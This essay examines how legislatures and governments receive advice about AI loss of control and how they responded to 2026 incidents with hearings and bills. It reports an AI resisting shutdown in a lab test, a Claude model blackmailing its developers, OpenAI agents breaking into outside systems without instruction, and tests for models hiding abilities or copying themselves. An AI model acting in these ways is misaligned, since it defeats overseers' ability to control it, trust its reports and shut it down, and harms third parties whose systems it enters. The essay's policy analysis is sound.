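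The charge of misleading people is more serious. One newspaper article that García Martínez shared had a headline about a "scheming" ChatGPT that had tried to avoid being shut down. The story came from a laboratory test in which researchers had often told the model to pursue its goal at all costs. A legislator who sees only the headline will get a false idea of how ChatGPT normally behaves. García Martínez also writes as if everyone agreed that superintelligence can't be developed safely, which many AI researchers dispute.

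She would answer that she repeats what leading scientists have said, in their own words, and that softening the message would be dishonest. "They deserve to hear the truth from you," she tells other campaigners. Advocates should be sincere, but a sincere briefing can still be unbalanced. She could also tell parliamentarians that AI researchers disagree widely about the danger, and that their median estimate of 5% in the largest survey is still alarming. A parliamentarian who knew about the disagreement would be better prepared when a minister cites eminent people who hold a different view.

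## Where legislatures get technical advice

Campaigners such as ControlAI reach only the politicians who agree to meet them. Legislatures also have more permanent sources of technical advice: research offices, government institutes, experts on loan, company lobbyists and, recently, chatbots. It matters who chooses the questions these sources answer and who funds them, because a legislator may never hear about the control problem if nobody involved has a reason to raise it.

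### The office that Congress closed

In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that congressional committees seeking expert advice on a government science programme relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money". Unlike the president, Congress had no independent scientific advisers. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give it early warning of the good and bad effects of new technology.

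Legislators chose most of the questions that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied. Any committee chair could request a study, including on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the work and could also start studies. OTA described the options and their consequences but did not recommend any. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* puts OTA's output at about 750 publications, including background papers and memoranda as well as full assessments. Congress paid for all of OTA's work, and the budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995, about $40,000 for each member.

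Supporters credited OTA with shaping laws on energy, health care and national security. The most common complaint, even from supporters, was that it was slow. Studies could take 18 months or more, and some arrived after Congress had decided.

Many Republicans also thought OTA was biased, especially after it cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In a 1984 paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan, though it praised OTA's quality control. OTA's director asked three outside analysts to review OTA's study of the plan, and they commended it. Heritage replied that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence. Having a board with equal numbers from each party did not protect OTA from these accusations. An adviser who finds that a politically favoured technology is dangerous or won't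 work can expect to be accused of bias too.

A new Republican majority stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995 as part of a drive to shrink government. Ron Packard, who argued for the cut in the House, acknowledged OTA's "invaluable service" but thought that other agencies did the same work. A proposal to move a smaller version, with 50 fewer jobs, into the Congressional Research Service failed. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office just by funding it. The House tried to do so in 2019 with $6 million, but the final budget left the money out. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million a year.

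The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has taken over part of OTA's job. Its science team had 49 staff in 2019 and expected to have 175 in 2025. According to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), the team had published 32 full technology assessments and 53 two-page briefings since 2019. In 2024 it also gave members 90 quick consultations, some within 24 hours, which largely addresses the old complaint about speed. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, still calls the team only "better than nothing".

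GAO often chooses its own assessment subjects to anticipate what several committees will need. This lets it study a danger that no committee has asked about, but there may be no legislator waiting for the result. Two of its 2024 assessments were on generative AI. In May 2026 it started another, on AI and cybersecurity. EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity* lists the main questions, which concern people who use AI to attack or defend computer systems. None of these questions quite covers an agent that breaks into a system without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did that summer.

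GAO's managers say that by February 2025 they had responded to every congressional request on science and technology. If so, what Congress learns about AI may depend less on the number of analysts than on what members think to ask. But GAO's figures cover only its own output, so they don't show whether any report changed a vote.

### The German parliament's office

Germany copied OTA in 1990 and has kept its version, TAB, ever since. TAB advises the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. The Bundestag pays for the office, but an outside research institute runs it on a five-year contract that it has to win in open competition. Armin Grunwald, the head of TAB, describes the arrangement in *Science Advice to Parliaments* (2026). About every 18 months, the committees and party groups propose 40 to 50 topics, and TAB can take on around 12. The responsible committee chooses by consensus so that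 the governing parties can't exclude subjects that interest the opposition. Presumably this also allows one party to block a topic it dislikes.

TAB has survived several changes of majority, but Congress stopped funding OTA after Republicans won control in the 1994 election. TAB's consensus rule is a plausible reason for the difference, because every party helps choose the work and so has less cause to call it partisan. But German parties are also used to governing in coalitions, and two offices are too few to separate these explanations.

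Grunwald gives examples of direct influence. After TAB studied nanotechnology, the Bundestag called on the government in 2003 to fund research into the health risks of very small particles. A study of long power cuts, which predicted many deaths within days, led to a review of civil protection. He acknowledges that most of TAB's 200 or more reports have had a less direct effect, helping parties form a position on something new. He is an insider choosing his successes, but these cases do show legislators acting on a warning about a disaster that hadn't happened.

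The Bundestag received a study of generative AI six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In June 2026 its research committee approved a study of the potential and risks of AI agents. According to TAB, the agent study is one of 12 new projects that will run in succession until the end of 2027.

An 18-month study may be too slow. Kanishka Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a statement to the UK Parliament by the minister for AI, reports that in tests, the length of cybersecurity tasks AI models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate it grows about twelvefold in 18 months, so a description of what agents can do would be badly out of date by the time legislators read it. Offices like TAB are better suited to questions whose answers change slowly, such as who should pay when an agent causes damage.

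### A government laboratory

Narayan's figures came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models itself instead of collecting what other experts have written. The government set it up in 2023 and funds it, and it is part of the science ministry. It has over 100 technical staff, according to its advertisement for a new director, and its research agenda includes alignment and control. In *Our 2025 year in review* (2025), its then director, Adam Beaumont, reported that it had tested more than 30 leading models. It had also built a test for early signs that a model can copy itself, and tried out ways to catch models that hide their abilities during testing. No other public adviser described here works as directly on loss of control.

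To recruit these people, the government had to relax its pay and hiring rules. Transformer reports that the institute is exempt from civil service pay limits. Technical staff receive an allowance on top of a base salary, and most offers have been between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, still far less than senior researchers can earn at a frontier developer. The institute can also fill some posts without the open competition that the law normally requires. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the candidates the institute wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying.

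The AI Security Institute advises ministers before it advises Parliament. It published its first report on AI trends only in December 2025, and until then had mostly shared its results within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. When the government employs the experts, ministers can decide how much legislators hear and when. The same imbalance between the executive and the legislature led the US Congress to create the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

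Working inside government brings the institute close to decision-makers. Its current directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026. The Prime Minister's Office published the letter the next day, when Burnham also gave his warning about control of AI. The timing doesn't prove that the letter prompted the warning, but few advisers to a legislature can expect a prime minister to publish their letters.

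The institute's main weakness is that it depends on the companies it examines. Developers let it test some models before release, but the law doesn't require them to. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of legal powers to get access to models among the gaps in UK regulation (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). A tester who needs a company's permission has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. Beaumont says developers cooperate because the tests are rigorous. That may be true, but nobody knows what developers would do if the institute advised ministers to block a release. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

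### A report shared by many governments

The *International AI Safety Report* is meant to give every government the same evidence. Countries at the UK's 2023 AI summit asked for it. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to comment on drafts, but the writing team, led by Bengio, has the final say on the content. For the 2026 edition, nine of the 14 people in the secretariat worked for the UK's AISI, so the UK presumably pays much of the cost.

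The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, makes no policy recommendations, which was also OTA's practice. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree sharply about superintelligence, so a legislator who reads it gets a better sense of the disagreement among experts than one briefed by a campaigner. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reviewed drafts. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most capable AI and drops subjects such as bias and copyright. Its section on loss of control takes up about eight of the roughly 150 pages before the references.

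A busy MP is unlikely to read the whole 150-page document, and no published study shows how many legislators or aides have read any of it. Its influence probably depends on other advisers using it to write something shorter.

### Borrowed experts and short courses

The US Congress also gets expertise from fellowships and courses that outsiders run. These are some of the best known:

| Programme | Who takes part | What it provides |
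|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship | Experts in new technologies | A placement in Congress or a federal agency |
| TechCongress | Technologists | A placement in a legislator's office |
| FAI's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship | Mid-career staff from Congress and the administration | Training in AI policy |
| Stanford's boot camp | Congressional staff from both parties | A few days of talks by academics and other experts |

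The courses reach few people. Stanford's first boot camp devoted to AI, in August 2022, lasted three days and had 25 participants, according to Stanford HAI's *HAI Policy Boot Camp* (2022). Congress has about 12,000 aides, so training them all once at 25 a year would take 480 years. The sessions covered subjects including jobs, privacy, deepfakes, health care and competition with China, and Stanford's account doesn't mention loss of control.

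A placement reaches even fewer people but gives one office an expert for about a year. Kiri Wagstaff, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory for almost two decades, advised Senator Mark Kelly in 2023 and 2024. She was one of six AI fellows in a "rapid response" group organised by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), and flew to Washington 15 days after her interview. In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (2026), she describes analysing bills, meeting companies and federal agencies, and training Kelly's staff to use AI. She found Congress "hungry for technical expertise", with about 90 openings for 36 AAAS congressional fellows.

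Wagstaff also drew up a list of ideas for AI laws, and Kelly told her which ones mattered most to him. One of them became a bill for a national campaign to teach consumers what AI can and can't do. Kelly introduced it with Mike Rounds, a Republican, in July 2024, and supporters reintroduced it in 2025 as part of a broader education bill. "Safety" is one of twelve areas of concern about AI that Wagstaff lists. Others include copyright, elections and finance.

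Serena Booth, a computer scientist in the same group, also advised the Senate. Her *AI Governance and Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor* (2025) focuses on how existing laws, especially consumer protection laws in financial services, apply to AI and where Congress needs to fill gaps. A Senate office would struggle to do this useful work without someone like Booth. Neither account puts much emphasis on loss of control. A fellow works on what the senator wants, so an office can have an excellent AI researcher on staff and still do nothing about the control problem.

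Critics worry about who funds these fellowships. In 2023 Politico reported that Horizon's main funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI. Later that year it reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund the AAAS group, which included Booth and Wagstaff. Funders can have influence without giving fellows instructions. They can support programmes that tend to select people who share their outlook, and a fellow who hopes to work for a company later may be reluctant to annoy it.

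Kosar replies that privately funded fellowships do more good than harm, particularly if they persuade skilled people to stay in government. Without the fellowships, many offices would have to rely on lobbyists, who are openly paid to take a side. The senator also decides what to do with a fellow's advice, as Kelly did with Wagstaff's list. But Transformer also quotes Kosar asking why Congress needs the technology industry to provide its expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself?" He thinks members are discouraged from asking for more staff because voters believe Congress already has too many. I think this is a better argument for public funding than against the fellows, who at least know enough to notice when a company's claim is wrong.

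### Companies as advisers

Companies know things about their models that nobody else does, so legislators have to ask them. In 2025, Meta spent $26 million lobbying the US government, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI spent $6 million combined. The total of $48.5 million is slightly more than OTA's final budget, which Transformer puts at $45 million in today's money. Only some of that lobbying was about AI, but these four companies are a small part of the industry, and OTA had to cover every technology.

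The best figures on access to ministers come from the UK. For their study of ControlAI, lgonza and a co-author counted ministers' meetings about AI listed in official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025. They found 314 at the science ministry, about five a week, with 8.7 industry voices for every voice from outside industry. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for everyone outside industry combined.

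Both have ties to ControlAI, which had no recorded meetings at the ministry, and they present the ratio as evidence of the obstacles ControlAI faces. They acknowledge that meeting companies is part of a minister's job. A science ministry that wants investment will meet many investors, and the disclosures don't show what anybody said. The count also leaves out informal contacts and meetings with ministers' political advisers, and the ministry's own experts at AISI don't need to request a meeting. The ratio is still good evidence that ministers hear companies' arguments far more often than those of academics or campaigners.

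Politico reported in 2024 that lobbying had changed what important members of Congress thought about frontier models. IBM and Meta led a loose campaign, with support from Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. They presented AI as more a business opportunity than a threat to human survival, and argued that strict safety rules would help China. Ted Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement and described himself as "freaked out" by advanced AI, now wanted to know what specific danger a law would prevent before he supported it. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, had spent months talking to IBM and its allies. He said his colleagues had become more realistic and no longer expected "an army of evil robots".

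Lobbying may not have been the main cause. In 2024 there were few concrete examples of AI systems escaping their operators' control, so Lieu's question was reasonable even if no lobbyist had suggested it. Lobbyists also had no clear effect in the *Limits of Lobbying* experiments, though the bills in those experiments were already advancing. Members of Congress who hadn't yet settled their views on AI may have been easier to influence. Even if they were, Obernolte returned to the subject and had co-written a draft law on frontier models by June 2026.

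### Asking a chatbot

Policymakers increasingly get information from AI. In the Penta Group's survey of US federal policymakers, the share who said AI informed their view of a topic rose from 17% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, which Hawkins reports is level with experts and web searches. Six in ten used AI at least once a day, most often for background research or writing. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use it daily (69% against 57%), and 13% of Democrats avoided it entirely, compared with 5% of Republicans.

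A Washington Post investigation, also published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, describes how members of Congress and their staff use chatbots. Senator Tommy Tuberville talks to ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives and compares it to talking to an expert, though he isn't sure it is always right. One House subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions. In the summer of 2026, an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer into the public summary of an amendment without removing the words "Claude responded".

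The House has bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot. Its rules forbid staff to enter constituents' personal information into a chatbot or to let one finalise legislation, but most of the staff interviewed didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case where they were enforced. Some offices are stricter. Senator Elissa Slotkin requires her staff to take AI training and carries out unannounced checks.

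A chatbot is a cheap adviser that answers immediately. Legislators choose what to ask it, including the kind of "silly question" that British parliamentarians were glad to ask García Martínez. But the answer comes from a product of the companies that Congress is trying to regulate. If a committee asks a chatbot whom to invite to a hearing on AI safety, its developer's choices in training could affect who gives evidence, even if nobody at the company intended that. TAB's *Generative AI and parliamentary TA* raises similar concerns about using AI in TAB's own work. Doing so might speed up research but reduce the range of perspectives and increase dependence on technology companies.

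Researchers could fairly easily test whether chatbots favor their own developers. They could ask chatbots from several companies to assess the same AI liability bill, then check whether each one rated provisions that would help its developer more favorably. It would be harder to find out whether the answers mislead legislators in ways nobody planned. Systems trained on people's feedback have sometimes become more convincing without becoming more accurate, and an aide with ten minutes to prepare for a hearing would struggle to tell a convincing answer from an accurate one.

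## What lawmakers have said and done about loss of control

Lawmakers' speeches, hearings, bills and votes are a public record of how they use the advice they get. That record has become much more informative since the spring of 2026, because lawmakers now have real incidents to respond to as well as arguments.

### Who in Congress takes AGI seriously

*What Washington Says About AGI*, an analysis posted on the online forum LessWrong around the start of 2026, tried to cover every member of the US Congress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements on AI. GPT-4o scored the members on how seriously they took AGI, how worried they seemed about a danger to humanity as a whole, and how much competition with China drove their views. On the China scale, 0 meant that a member didn't mention China or thought it irrelevant, and 100 meant that competition with China was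 the member's only motive. When GPT-4o had more than one likely answer, the score was an average weighted by probability, so a 60% chance of 90 and a 40% chance of 30 would give 66. The whole analysis cost about $300 to run.

Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, or 28% of the 535 seats. The author judged that roughly 20 members took AGI seriously and named 21 of them: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and the independent senator Bernie Sanders. Scores for AGI showed no obvious relationship with ideology, but most of the members who seemed most worried about human survival were Democrats. Similarly, by the author's descriptions, nine of the ten named Democrats were at least partly concerned about safety, compared with four of the ten named Republicans.

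The other seven talked mainly about beating China. Nancy Mace, a Republican, said that if America fell behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". A member who believes this may take AGI very seriously and want to build it as fast as possible. Most members who discussed AI brought up China, and the most conservative were the most likely to talk only about that.

These results are less precise than they look. A member may have spoken about the issue even if Claude found no quote, since a web search can miss remarks in committee videos. The author checked many of the quotes and found few mistakes, but only spot-checked GPT-4o's scores and calls them noisy. A commenter who works in policy also warned that some of the politicians who speak best about a problem are the most beholden to special interests, and can say they are worried while still finding a flaw in every bill.

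Three of the members of Congress most concerned about safety have technical training: Bill Foster used neural networks in particle physics in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a degree in computer science, and Don Beyer was studying for a master's in machine learning at 75. The author concludes that members who know the technology fear it, but looking up the degrees of members already known to be worried can't support that conclusion. Jay Obernolte has a master's degree in AI, and in 2024 he was pleased that his colleagues had stopped expecting evil robots.

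Later events provide a partial test of the list. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, who are both on it, went on to propose a compulsory "kill switch" for AI, and Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. But a low score was a poor guide to who would act, since only one of the five main sponsors of the leading bills on frontier AI in December 2026, Beyer, is on the list. One of the other four, the California Democrat Adam Schiff, wrote in September that he had been hearing about an existential threat to humankind "for years" (Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Either he had said little about it in public or the search missed it.

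### Why another count found a party divide

In June 2026 the Washington news outlet NOTUS published a count that seems to contradict the LessWrong analysis. Its reporter Anusha Mathur collected public statements and bills from as many members as possible and classified 256 members as generally positive about AI, generally critical, or mixed. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15% of either party took the other party's usual view.

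Both counts could be right, because they measure different things. Mathur's measured whether members wanted more rules or fewer. Ron Wyden's worry about privacy counted as criticism, and Mike Lee's call for faster permits for AI infrastructure counted as support, though neither has much to do with AGI. Mathur would class a Republican who expects superintelligence within a few years and wants America to build it as "positive", and a Democrat who dislikes data centres but has never thought about AGI as "critical".

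Unlike the LessWrong author, Mathur emailed every member to ask if the label was right. Ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements. She moved about a dozen Democrats out of the critical group after their press officers objected that "critical" was too simple. Without those changes, the Democrats' figure would have been nearly 70% too. Dave Min, for instance, had said in April that unless politicians dealt with AI's effects there would be "a revolution on our hands". When Mathur called him critical, he sent a statement about AI's exciting innovations, and she moved him to mixed.

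The objections show that a quote from a hearing can overstate how far a politician is willing to go, though it's unclear whether they made her labels more accurate or only more flattering. Only one Republican office asked for a change, and it wanted its lawmaker to appear more enthusiastic about AI.

### What state committees left out

Committee reports take months of work, so they are often more considered than statements by individuals. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied all 18 state AI committee reports they could find, most from 2023 to 2025. They matched every risk mentioned in the reports to the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks from 65 research documents. This let them compare how often committees and researchers mentioned the same kind of risk.

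| Risk | Share of state reports that mention it | Share of research documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 61% | 70% |
| Misinformation | 44% | 46% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 13% | 57% |
| AI pursuing its own goals, against human goals or values | 0% | 48% |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the last row. If each committee had been as likely as a research document to mention the risk, the probability that all 18 would omit it would be about one in 130,000. But Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the committees. The research documents are in the catalogue because they classify risks, whereas ten of the committees wanted to improve government services and eleven wanted economic growth. Few states have a frontier developer to regulate, and a task force on Indiana's use of AI, for example,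 had no particular reason to discuss superintelligence.

California did have a reason, and its 2023 report is among the 18. By 2026 the state had changed its approach completely. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a report that Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned called in November 2026 for the state to have the power to order emergency shutdowns and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains a more powerful successor by itself. Xavier Becerra, elected to succeed Newsom, promised to start work on the recommendations in January.

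### From forums to hearings

Congress heard warnings about AI well before the incidents of 2026. Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed "insight forums" on AI. One had the phrase "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" in its title, and its guests included Bengio, Russell and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a plan that called for $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research. The plan also encouraged committees to define AGI better and estimate how likely and how dangerous it was. At the end of the year, a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats agreed on a long list of recommendations. Neither effort produced a federal law on loss of control.

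In June 2025 a House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. According to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, members showed an understanding that "would have been unthinkable just months ago". Jill Tokuda asked whether a country that lost control of its AI could create an independent superintelligence that everybody would have to deal with. Neal Dunn brought up an experiment in which a Claude model blackmailed its developers. Moran asked about AI that automates AI research, and Raja Krishnamoorthi said he was working on a bill to require AGI to be "aligned with human values".

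Tokuda's question and another member's expression of alarm both referred to the testimony of one witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Whoever invited him had considerable influence over what the committee discussed. It is also unclear how much the members' alarm affected their votes. In the same weeks, Congress was considering a ten-year block on most state AI laws, which the House had already passed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, but many senators were thinking about children's safety, copyright or states' rights.

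Beall also attended a House subcommittee's roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" in April 2026. Anthropic had recently announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at getting through computer security that the company let only selected customers use it. Many members were worried about it, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026). But most of the fears they raised were about other things, such as civil servants putting sensitive data into chatbots, fake pornography, energy use and the war with Iran.

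Eli Crane, a Republican, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he didn't think AI would kill us, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. John McGuire worried that an AI model might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it classified the action as immoral. A system that overrules its operators is also a control problem, though McGuire evidently had a military problem in mind. Maxwell Frost doubted that Congress would act before "the house is on fire".

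By September 2026 Sanders was organising a closed briefing for both parties. The expected speakers were Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face (LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The evidence available to lawmakers had changed since 2023, when senators heard mostly arguments. In 2025 members were quoting a laboratory experiment, and by 2026 they could question someone who had examined a real attack.

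### The warnings of 2026

Muehlhauser's hopeful argument assumed that leaders would respond to visible warnings. Several such warnings came in 2026, and American politicians did a lot in the months before and after them.

| 2026 | Warning | Political response in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos because of its hacking ability | House roundtable |
| May to July | OpenAI's agents break into outside systems, including Hugging Face's | Draft House bill on frontier AI (4 June); FRONTIER and Kill Switch bills (23 July) |
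| September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic and warns of extinction; Australia learns that an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal in June | Senate talks on a safety bill; Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack; bill to ban superintelligence (23 September) |
| October | OpenAI's published cases of misbehaving agents reach 19 | White House sets up a Super Intelligence Force |
| November and December | Anthropic and OpenAI report that AI is speeding up their own AI research | Revised FRONTIER bill and SAFE AI outline (19 November); MONITOR bill (3 December) |

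Fortune reported the count of 19 cases in "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents..." (October 2026). Most were from May or June, so lawmakers learned of them months later.

On 23 July, Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, which would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a shutdown if a system could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)). In 2024 Lieu had wanted to know what specific danger a law would prevent, and his bill suggests that he had since identified one.

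A researcher's resignation seems to have influenced the Senate more than a break-in did, perhaps partly because Congress is usually away in August. The researcher, Coxon, warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. On 10 September, Semafor's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. People who knew about the talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would have given AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state laws.

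The bill didn't appear the following week, and a month later the senators were still far from agreement. Republican leaders were divided about whether to do anything. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes the House speaker, Mike Johnson, on the companies: "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He feared that a moratorium would end America's lead over China. President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, disagreed that it was a hoax but wanted the industry to design its own rules first. Several senators said Republicans hadn't discussed AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch that day.

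Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups then wrote to Senate leaders, calling for a strong response to the summer's incidents and whistleblower disclosures. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, on the left, to the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. They wanted government, not companies, to set binding standards, and complained that companies had not been fully open about loss of control of unreleased models.

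Trump's administration went on to do more than his post implied. In October the White House set up the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which also describes the administration's current approach as approval before release in all but name. Although Trump called the danger a hoax, his administration has asked more of frontier developers than Congress has. It is hard to say how much more, because the White House showed its voluntary framework for reviewing models to a few companies but not to the public. More than two dozen advocates asked it to publish the details, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued.

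Only the states have passed laws, and California started before the warnings. In September 2025 Governor Newsom signed a law that makes large frontier developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It counts a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk. In September 2026 he signed two more laws, one on independent organisations to assess new models and one on a register of AI auditors. The deadlines are January 2028 for the assessors and January 2029 for the register, so neither law will do much about models released in the next year.

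### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in September, but in recent Congresses only 1–2% of all bills have become law. Sponsoring a bill is a stronger commitment than giving a speech, because others can read and attack the bill's details, but the bill places no burden on the industry before a vote.

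Some of these bills are mainly statements of principle. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a new cabinet department to police the industry. A more modest bill, introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control.

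By December 2026, three proposals had enough detail and support for Hashim and colleagues to call them serious. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have somebody evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
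| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, before internal use as well as release |
| Most relevant to loss of control | Treats self-improving AI as a catastrophic risk | Developers would need a licence for advanced models | Regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight |
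| Status on 4 December | Revision of a bill from July | New bill | Discussion draft |

MONITOR would require a licence only before release, which would have come too late in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during training and testing. SAFE AI would have models tested before a company used them internally, but even that might have been too late, because some of the break-in happened during tests.

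SAFE AI deals most directly with the control problem. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, hold companies to limits on the growth of their models' capabilities or on the resources they put into development. The center could also require "meaningful human oversight" of development, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as those OpenAI's agents took against Hugging Face.

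Most of the SAFE AI bill, though not its emergency power to halt models, would take effect only after 18 months. In November 2026 Christiano, who was among the optimists in 2013, estimated about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development continued on its current path. If he is right, there is at least a one-in-three chance that most of the bill would take effect too late, even if Congress passed it this month.

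Congress won't pass the bill this month, because it is still a draft and would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to start again. Democrats won both houses by wide margins in November, according to WilmerHale's "The 2026 Midterms and AI" (November 2026), but in the new Congress they will still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. Maloy is so far the only Republican behind any of the three proposals. Obernolte co-wrote the original FRONTIER bill and has not formally joined the new one, but Trahan says they are still talking.

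### Europe, Australia and China

Politicians elsewhere saw the same warnings, and comparing them helps to show how much of the American response was peculiarly American.

The European Union wrote loss of control into its rules before 2026, in response to arguments rather than incidents. Its AI Act has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, and the code of practice that helps companies comply with them lists loss of control as one of four risks to assess. On 27 July 2026, four days after the House bills, an amendment took effect that postpones the Act's duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). That delay has little to do with loss of control, because "high-risk" here mostly means uses such as screening job applicants or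 deciding who gets credit. The European Commission had proposed the amendment in November 2025, well before the summer's attacks.

The same amendment shows how quickly legislators can react to a harm everybody can picture. It banned apps that make fake nude images of people, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's "AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying" (December 2026). Hardly anyone defends such apps, and banning them costs the economy almost nothing. As with CFCs, the cost of the remedy may matter more than the size of the danger.

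Australia offers clearer evidence of how a warning can affect policy. In December 2025 its government dropped a plan for compulsory AI safeguards and chose to rely mostly on existing laws. In September 2026 it learned that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal three months earlier. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tougher rules (Information Age, "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach", November 2026). Australia had no national election in 2026, so campaigning is a less likely explanation for the change than in the United States. It is less clear whether the breach made the government worry about controlling AI. A foreign company had got into health records and taken months to tell anyone, which would have angered ministers even if a human hacker had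 done it. Rules on reporting breaches would address that complaint without making AI easier to control.

Chinese officials have talked about loss of control for longer than most of their Western counterparts. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI safety framework that mentioned AI acquiring resources, copying itself and trying to seize control from people. A 2025 revision made preventing loss of control one of its principles. At Davos in January 2025 the vice-premier Ding Xuexiang warned against disorderly competition between countries over AI, calling it a "grey rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. These actions and statements can't have been responses to the incidents of 2026 or to an election.

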